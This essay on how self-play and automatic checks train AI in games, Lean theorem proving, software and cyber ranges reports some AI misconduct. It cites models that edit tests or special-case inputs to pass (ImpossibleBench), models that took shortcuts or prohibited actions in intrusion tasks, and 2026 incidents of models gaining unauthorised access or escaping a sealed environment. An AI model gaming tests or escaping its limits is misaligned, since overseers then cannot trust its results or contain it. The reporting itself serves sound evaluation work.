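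Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten simulated drivers to move around a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another driver. They ran the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs all the drivers learned to keep left, and in others all learned to keep right. Drivers did well with others from their own run, but a driver's score fell when the researchers put it among nine that kept to the opposite side.

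A little human data would solve this problem. The researchers gave a new driver 20 observations of the existing traffic, two for each of the ten drivers, and trained it to match them while it practised. These were enough for it to settle on the same side of the road as the existing traffic, but far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

Language is harder because there are many more conventions to choose from. In a second experiment, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separately trained pairs couldn't understand each other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applies the same point to communication with people, arguing that an agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play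 would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Self-play can also settle on a bad convention. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's third game, two players could gather plants for a small, safe reward or hunt a stag for a large reward, which they got only if they reached the stag together. Hunting is a worse choice than gathering while the other player is still learning, so ordinary self-play didn't find the joint hunt in any run. In this game, copying a few examples from players who already hunted led to a better result than self-play alone.

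### Many moves and hidden information

Players in chess and Go see the whole board and choose from relatively few legal moves per turn, roughly 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Games with hidden information or many more moves can show whether self-play needs those advantages.

StarCraft is a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time, choosing from an enormous number of possible actions. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned by copying human games, then improved by competing against versions of itself. DeepMind reported in 2019 that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder, though this doesn't show that it could reliably beat the best. The zero-sum guarantee applies to a finished strategy but doesn't help an untrained program find one, and a program that acts at random in such a game hardly ever finds a sensible plan.

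Generals.io, a simpler online war game, shows how much of this difficulty is due to limited computing power. Each player tries to capture the other's general on a map that is mostly hidden. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a history of the project, explains that a player making random moves almost never captures the general on a full-size board, so evenly matched beginners get almost no wins or losses to learn from. The first version of the program therefore copied 16,320 games by strong human players, which put it in roughly the top 150 on the public ladder. Self-play took it only into the top 100. It had settled on constant attack, and people who knew how to defend could beat it.

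The next version of the agent used a simulator 10,000 times faster. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial.

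In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so much more is hidden than in Texas hold'em poker, which has 1,326 possible hands. Hidden information changes what a good move is. For example, a bluff works only if the player doesn't bluff too often, so its value depends on what the player would have done with other pieces in the same place.

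DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and reached what *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls human-expert level. It ranked third on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The best human players remained ahead until Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained Ataraxos, also without human games (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). To prevent cycles, they changed its strategy in large steps early in training while pulling it strongly towards random play, then reduced both the step size and the pull. A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program used those guesses to search ahead before each move.

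Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while the program couldn't adapt to him. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars, about a five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepNash. Better methods therefore made it cheap to overcome the problem of hidden information.

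### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European great power, move at the same time and need temporary alliances to make progress. A player can have more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA on a version without conversation between players. Because random actions are nearly always useless, DORA looked for new ones by making small changes to actions it already considered good.

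Self-play passed human level in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, despite the huge number of possible actions. The program DORA learned the variant without human data and played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It took 87% of the points, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

The results were different in the full game. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another, so an agent equal to its opponents would score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games. The "human start" agent used DORA's general method but began with networks trained on human games.

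| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human start | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA beat SearchBot easily when DORA had the majority, but did worse than average when SearchBot had the majority. An attack in Diplomacy often needs another player's support, and the two orders have to match exactly. An agent whose conventions differ from the other players' gets no support, however well it calculates. Two DORA agents from separate training runs had the same trouble with each other. One copy scored 7.5% among six of the other, and 3.2% the other way round. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that independent runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength, as one would expect in games that don't depend on shared conventions.

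In its published test, DORA did poorly among programs that had learned from people. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* quotes the paper on Cicero, Meta's later Diplomacy program, as saying that such an agent did poorly among several human players, but the test included only bots as opponents. The broader claim may still be true, since human players share conventions too, and Cicero's designers penalised it during self-play for straying too far from human behaviour.

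The game is zero-sum even with seven players, since the map is limited. The guarantee fails because two players can gain together at a third's expense. Self-play can still work with more than two players, and it produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little to gain from cooperating. The human-start agent's 36.3% suggests that, where allies matter, a system can learn the conventions from people and still improve a great deal by practice. That satisfies the looser meaning of "without human data" but not the strict one.

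### Gaps that an opponent can exploit

No program for a large game reaches an exact equilibrium. The two-player version of DORA beat top human players by a wide margin. To see how far it was from an equilibrium, Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained other agents purely to beat it. The best of these won 90.5% of their games against DORA, and 85.8% when DORA did extra searching before each move.

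The best-known example of an exploitable weakness in a superhuman self-play program is in KataGo, which plays Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without being good at Go in general. The attacker induced KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

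Defending against this attack has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training against one new attacker after another, and using a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all three.

Self-play leaves such gaps because a program practises mainly in positions its own style produces. If neither copy ever builds the dangerous ring, neither learns to guard against it. Funes's *Adapting to the Real Problem* describes an older program for the video game Tron that had stopped improving through self-play alone and became an expert only after games against people helped select its best versions.

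How much this matters depends on the opponent. The attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, which few human players can do. Ataraxos held up against a champion who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, but that doesn't show it would hold up against an attacker trained to beat it. A rival in a contest for power would have strong reason to build such an attacker.

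### What games provide

*Where is the world rich in feedback?* lists several features that make self-play work well in chess and Go, including a small number of possible moves and games that seldom end in a draw. Some have turned out to be helpful rather than necessary. DORA coped with $10^{20}$ actions, and AlphaZero drew more than 800 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. Hidden information isn't a barrier either. Most of the games where self-play passed human level have two opposed sides, with six-player poker as an exception, and all of them share these features:

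- **Exact rules.** They settle which moves are legal and what each one does. A general has no complete list of what an enemy might do, and even a wargame covers only what its designers thought to include.
- **A free and perfect simulator.** The game on the computer is the real game, so nothing goes wrong when the program leaves training. The simulator for Generals.io produces over 40 million positions a second on one graphics processor. A simulated economy or battlefield may run quickly too, but nobody knows how closely it matches the real one.
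- **A clear result.** The rules settle who has won, whereas people can disagree for decades about who gained from a treaty.
- **Short episodes.** A game of Generals.io can last a thousand moves, but a computer gets through them quickly and starts again. A political campaign takes months or years.

Sokota and colleagues think their methods could be useful in military conflict, finance and negotiation, all of which involve hidden information. But they limit the claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", and nobody has built such a simulator for most strategic domains.

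## Automatic checks in mathematics and software

In mathematics and software, a computer can often check an attempt without simulating anything in the outside world. It can check whether a proof follows from its premises, or whether a program returns the right output for a given input.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that other experts can fill in. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems that called for such proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to establish whether such a proof is correct without expert review. Feedback on prose proofs is therefore slow and expensive.

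Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in full, so that a computer can check every step. It treats a statement as a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q as a pair and returns the pair in reverse order. Lean's kernel, which makes the final check, confirms that the function returns the right type of object, and it checks a thousand-page proof in the same way.

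People seldom write these objects by hand. They use tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by one step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) turns this process into something like a one-player game. The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and each move subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a move splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts, which encourages splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

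Lean accepts no invalid proofs unless its kernel has a bug, however strong the system that writes them. Developers still have to block shortcuts. For example, Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the placeholder "sorry". A system rewarded for finished proofs could learn to use it everywhere. Hubert and colleagues' environment rejects any step that uses the placeholder, and a separate final check confirms that each proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

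Lean can also check a proof without an answer key, even if nobody has proved the theorem before, so its feedback stays exact on problems that humans cannot solve.

### How AlphaProof learned

Hubert and colleagues used this environment to train AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that began with human proofs and then practised. Training had four stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics.
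2. It copied people. The researchers took about 300,000 examples of a position and the tactic that a person chose there, all from proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
3. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, which made about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof practised on these statements. For each attempt, the system told it at random either to prove the statement or to disprove it. The network guided a search through possible tactics, as in AlphaZero, and Lean checked the result. The network then trained on the successful attempts and discarded the failures.

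Hubert and colleagues count individual steps for the human data and problem statements for the machine data. Silver and Sutton count proofs, a hundred thousand by humans and a hundred million generated, so their figures differ from these.

AlphaProof needed the million human problems because mathematics, unlike chess, has no fixed starting position and no evenly matched opponent. A theorem prover has to be given problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. AlphaProof's scheduler therefore gave high priority to statements that the program had proved on some recent attempts but not others, and low priority to those it always or never proved.

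The translations were often wrong. On a test of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. The errors did little harm in training, because a bad translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. They matter much more when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again on the problem itself. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof practised on these along with the original. It solved 33.2% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips per problem, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days per problem. The gain of 25 percentage points took 360,000 times as much computing, though many of the extra problems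 had never been solved by searching alone, however long it ran.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, which was remarkable at the time but one point short of a gold medal and below the best humans. People first translated the problems into the formal language Lean. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs then took two to three days of computing, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

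Through practice, AlphaProof improved well beyond the human proofs it had copied, but people still supplied the text, the initial examples, the problems and the library of definitions. Lean's library lacked much of what olympiad geometry needs, so a different program had to handle it. Hubert and colleagues regard the library's limits as the main obstacle to research mathematics, where progress often requires inventing new concepts as well as solving problems stated in existing ones.

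### Systems that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes its own programming puzzles, so it doesn't depend on people for them. One language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The computer then runs the code to check the answer.

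The proposer needs a reason to write useful puzzles. Zhao and colleagues have the solver try each puzzle several times, call the share of successes $\bar r$, and pay the proposer:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer's average reward is highest for puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes eight attempts, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which peaks when $p$ is about 0.26. Harder puzzles bring a larger reward if the solver succeeds at least once, but puzzles that it almost never gets right usually produce no successes and therefore no reward. As the solver improves, the puzzles that bring the highest average reward become harder.

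Training on problems it set itself raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests, and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But it solved only 20% of the problems on a 2024 competition for American high-school students, so the experiment shows that self-set problems can replace human ones at a modest level and gives little evidence about the highest level.

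The "zero" in the name refers to the practice problems. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Stronger starting models gained more, with the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

Other systems replace different parts of the human contribution. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an agent that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. The agent needs software that people wrote, but no human bug reports or tests. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several more systems, including SPICE, which draws questions and answers from documents, and Agent0, which treats its own most common answer as correct.

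Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, starting with two untrained networks that see no human text. One writes programs that produce strings of data, and the other learns to predict those strings. Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept. They test whether the training helps with predicting natural data, which is very different from proving theorems.

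| System | Where its problems come from | How it scores answers | Human data it still uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Translations of human problems | Lean | Text, code, proofs and problems |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Running the program | Text and code from earlier training |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs that the model plants | Running the software | Earlier training and human-written software |
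| SPICE | The model, using documents | Answers from the documents | Earlier training and documents |
| Agent0 | The model | Majority vote of its own answers | Earlier training |
| Self-Play Pretraining | An untrained network | Comparing predictions with program output | None |

A system that sets its own problems still needs a reliable way to check its answers. If Agent0 makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the majority vote rewards the mistake. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a systematic study which found that self-play of this kind collapses by default if the system lacks either a filter on its training data or a reward tied to something real. The proposer depends on the check too. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a system can judge a problem's difficulty from its success rate only where it can tell success from failure.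 A model that sets itself essay questions can't judge their difficulty this way.

### Search against a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. A language model modifies some of the best programs so far, a scoring program rates the new versions, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. The user normally writes the scoring program. The language model can stay the same throughout, because the improvements are in the programs.

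AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the computing in AI and engineering. Multiplying two 4×4 grids by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 grid can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 grids, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting.

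AlphaEvolve found this method by improving a program that searches for such methods. The score depended on how few multiplications the program's methods needed, so it could show progress before the program reached a record. The final method is a list of formulas that anyone can check by multiplying them out. The saving is slight for one pair of small grids but grows when the method works on blocks within blocks. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, which have six levels of blocks, it uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

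Nobody knew the 48-step method before, so this is a clear case of practice producing something that could not have been copied from people. Such results don't depend on DeepMind's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

The human work now lies in writing the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for many months and discovered constraints they had not thought to write down. A mathematician can leave a lot unsaid when asking a colleague for a certain kind of object, but a search program will return whatever scores well. Matrix multiplication suits the method because its requirement is easy to state completely.

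### Research mathematics in 2026

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tier 4 to test AI on research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between the two results, Epoch fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. The scores therefore come from slightly different sets of problems, but the gain is far too large for the corrections to explain.

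FrontierMath checks answers against a key, so somebody already knew how to solve its problems. Open problems are a better test of whether AI has passed the best mathematicians. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from August 2026 that each solve a long-standing problem or make substantial progress on one. In May, AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Experts who read the August paper told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. The results may still be correct, but they rely more on earlier human work than OpenAI first suggested.

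In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to put it into Lean and check it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denies it. If the accusation is true, the proof is weaker evidence that the model can go beyond what people know, even if Lean verifies its logic.

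On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 groups of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others may contain errors.

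Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the papers without a Lean proof.

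Checking the rest will be slow. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that weeks later a number theorist whose own work the proof had simplified said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. The summary also reports that Alpöge, now at Anthropic, claimed in November to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and that researchers had verified the proof. Such a proof would be the most important result of all, but the report is second-hand and deserves caution until mathematicians describe the checking themselves.

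AI has very probably passed human level at proving theorems that somebody has already stated. No mathematician has settled open problems across so many fields in so short a time, and even if a good share of the unchecked papers fail, the ones with Lean proofs would be an extraordinary record. It is harder to judge whether AI does this reliably. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, which would show how often it succeeds and on what.

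The results are weaker evidence about how the model got so good. OpenAI has not named the model or published its prompts, and outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from practice with a checker rather than from reading mathematics. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because those questions were so specialised or ran so strongly against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

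### Tests that sample a program's behaviour

Software developers check programs mainly by running tests. A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the one the developer expects. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, which makes programming well suited to practice by AI. But tests cover only a sample of the inputs a program may receive. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible input pairs. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

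A program can therefore pass every test and still be wrong. A test can also reject a correct solution because it requires a detail that the task never mentioned. This problem was common in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real repair jobs from open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these jobs that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

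OpenAI looked only at tasks that were hard for models, so the rate for typical tasks is probably lower. But correct scores on hard tasks matter most for training a strong system. If the tests reject most of its correct solutions to those tasks, training pushes it towards whatever the tests accept.

Systems also learn to pass tests without doing the job. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions had to fail, so any pass meant that the model had prioritized passing the tests over following the instructions. In one version, based on SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Models used crude tricks, such as editing the tests, and ones that were harder to spot, such as adding a special case for the exact input that a test would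 try.

GPT-5 is an old model, and the 76% applies to tasks that could not be passed honestly. On ordinary tasks, a capable model can often succeed by doing the work, so it has less need to cheat. The experiment still shows that passing a test can be weak evidence of working code when the model can see the tests. Developers can hide some of the tests, and the researchers found that this nearly eliminated cheating. But hidden tests don't help with behaviour that no test covers, because training rewards the program equally whether or not that behaviour is correct.

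Developers can write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input. CompCert, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor, has such a proof. Hubert and colleagues note that such projects have typically required extensive expert work, which is why most software relies on tests. If AI makes these proofs much easier to produce, feedback on programs could be almost as exact as the feedback Lean gives in mathematics, at least for programs whose purpose somebody can write down.

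### Correct answers to the wrong question

Specifying the intended goal is hard even in mathematics, where people are used to being precise. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an audit of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems written in Lean. The audit found systematic differences between the formal statements and the original problems, so a system could solve the formal version of a problem without solving the original.

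OpenAI's biggest claims have had the same problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the company's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't match its Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean hasn't checked the written proof, which is the one people would read and build on.

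A sharper dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the theory's existence in the mathematical sense, which is part of another famous prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, that form counts only if the solver also establishes certain further properties, which the post argues OpenAI has not done. Both sides can accept the proof and still disagree about whether it proves what OpenAI announced. Settling that takes people who understand both the physics and the code.

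A checker can't identify which theorems are worth proving either. Lean accepts a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is a practical problem for systems that set their own questions. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura et al., 2025) used a language model to generate 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of human mathematics, then kept the 3,776 that were valid Lean and that a standard automatic tactic could not prove. That filter removes trivial conjectures, but it can keep ones that are hard to prove and of no interest to anybody.

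Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that self-play systems do drift towards artificially complicated theorems that lead to nothing useful. They model mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. If the network is well connected, the number of theorems a system has proved can grow exponentially as it wanders from each one to a neighbour. To keep the system from staying in one part of the network, they propose rewarding it for covering the network more evenly. This provides a measure of variety that is useful in training, but mathematicians value a theorem for what it explains and what it makes possible, which may take decades to become clear.

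In software, the matching question is whether a program is useful. A team can write a flawless specification for a product that nobody wants. Users show what they want by buying, complaining or leaving over weeks or months. The problem is much smaller where a computer can measure usefulness, such as through speed, memory or energy use. For example, a faster routine for multiplying matrices is useful to everyone who multiplies matrices, and a system can measure the gain and check the result in the same run.

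## Quick feedback in computer intrusion and AI research

Computer intrusion and AI research are the strategic domains closest to ordinary software. Much of the work in both is writing and running programs, so a computer can often score an attempt with a test or a timer. Skill in these domains also brings power more directly than skill in programming does, because intrusion gives access to rivals' networks and AI research can help improve AI in other domains.

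### Why a successful intrusion is easy to check

Security specialists practise breaking into computers on systems built for the purpose. In the simplest exercises, called capture-the-flag challenges, the organisers hide a string of characters (the flag) that an attacker can reach only by exploiting a weakness. The attacker succeeds by submitting the right string, which a computer can check almost instantly.

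This check is more dependable than the tests that developers run on ordinary software, which only sample what a program does. An intruder needs just one way in, so a single success is enough to show that an attack works. On real software, the check doesn't need an answer key either, because an attack that gets into a system has worked even if nobody knew about the weakness before. The feedback therefore stays exact beyond the level of the best human experts, as Lean's does for theorems that nobody has proved.

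Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network of many computers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the score rises as the attacker passes each one. Training can therefore favour the attempts that got furthest, which helps a model improve even when it cannot yet reach the database.

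A range is also easy to copy. It runs on virtual machines, programs that imitate whole computers, so its operator can save the network in its starting state and load a fresh copy for each attempt. SpecterOps, a firm that helped build the British government's ranges, says on its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* that customers can run many at once.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. One long attempt cost about $85 in model fees with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download. At those prices, 10,000 attempts would cost about $850,000 with Claude or $12,000 with DeepSeek. Few strategic domains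 offer automatic, graded and repeatable feedback so cheaply.

### The evaluations of April and May 2026

In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

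A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. The gap between three successes and six is only about 1.3 standard deviations, which chance alone produces fairly often. The long-run trend is better evidence of progress. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before the best models' success rate drops below 80%. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend would imply. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because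 they succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that later models have gone further on the range too, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing it.

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. The complaint may be fair to make about Anthropic's publicity, but the progress itself is more convincing because two companies reached a similar level independently.

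None of these results establishes that AI has passed human level at intrusion. If an expert can finish a range in 20 hours, a model that finishes it has matched the expert and perhaps worked faster. Anthropic claims more for the model's work on real software. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, so many that fixing them became slower than finding them. The count is self-reported, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws the best human experts would have missed. Anthropic's *System Card* for the later model Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the company saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

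It is also unclear how much of the models' skill came from practice and how much from text about computer security, because AISI tested them only after they were trained.

### Networks that do not fight back

The ranges omit much of what makes intrusion hard. AISI notes that they have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off security alerts. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

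A system that practised only on such a range could learn bad habits. Suppose one approach reaches the database quickly but sets off fifty alerts, while another takes longer and sets off none. Both would get full marks on the range, but on a defended network, an attacker using the first would probably be locked out long before reaching the database.

AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses. A developer could also train a second model to defend the network and let the two improve against each other. Attack and defence are close to a zero-sum contest, where self-play has worked best. But the models would learn only the moves the simulated network allows, and a real organisation's employees and suppliers may react in ways the range's designers never considered.

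How well practice carries over to real attacks probably depends on what the attacker is exploiting. A particular version of a program has the same flaws in a laboratory as in a bank, so for software, a copy can be as good as the original. *FrontierCyber*, from the AI evaluation company Irregular, describes tests that put real systems into a controlled environment for this reason. Irregular points out that searching for flaws in live systems depends on timing and luck, and that a flaw can't serve as a fresh test once it has been disclosed.

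It is harder for outsiders to copy how an organisation sets up and monitors its machines, but the organisation can do so itself. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of their own research platform. They found several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Models can also cheat on intrusion tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI gave five models tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the flag, and that all five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. A correct flag proves that the model obtained it, but a developer has to look at the whole attempt to learn whether the model used the skill the task was meant to teach.

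### The cost of practising safely

A system that practises intrusion is learning to get past barriers, which could include the ones that confine it to its practice network. A chess program can do no harm by finding an unexpected move.

In the summer of 2026, several AI models got past the limits set on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no connection. In a separate AISI test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there. OpenAI's models had meanwhile used a previously unknown weakness to escape from a sealed environment.

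Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. For several weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on those models in higher-risk environments. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

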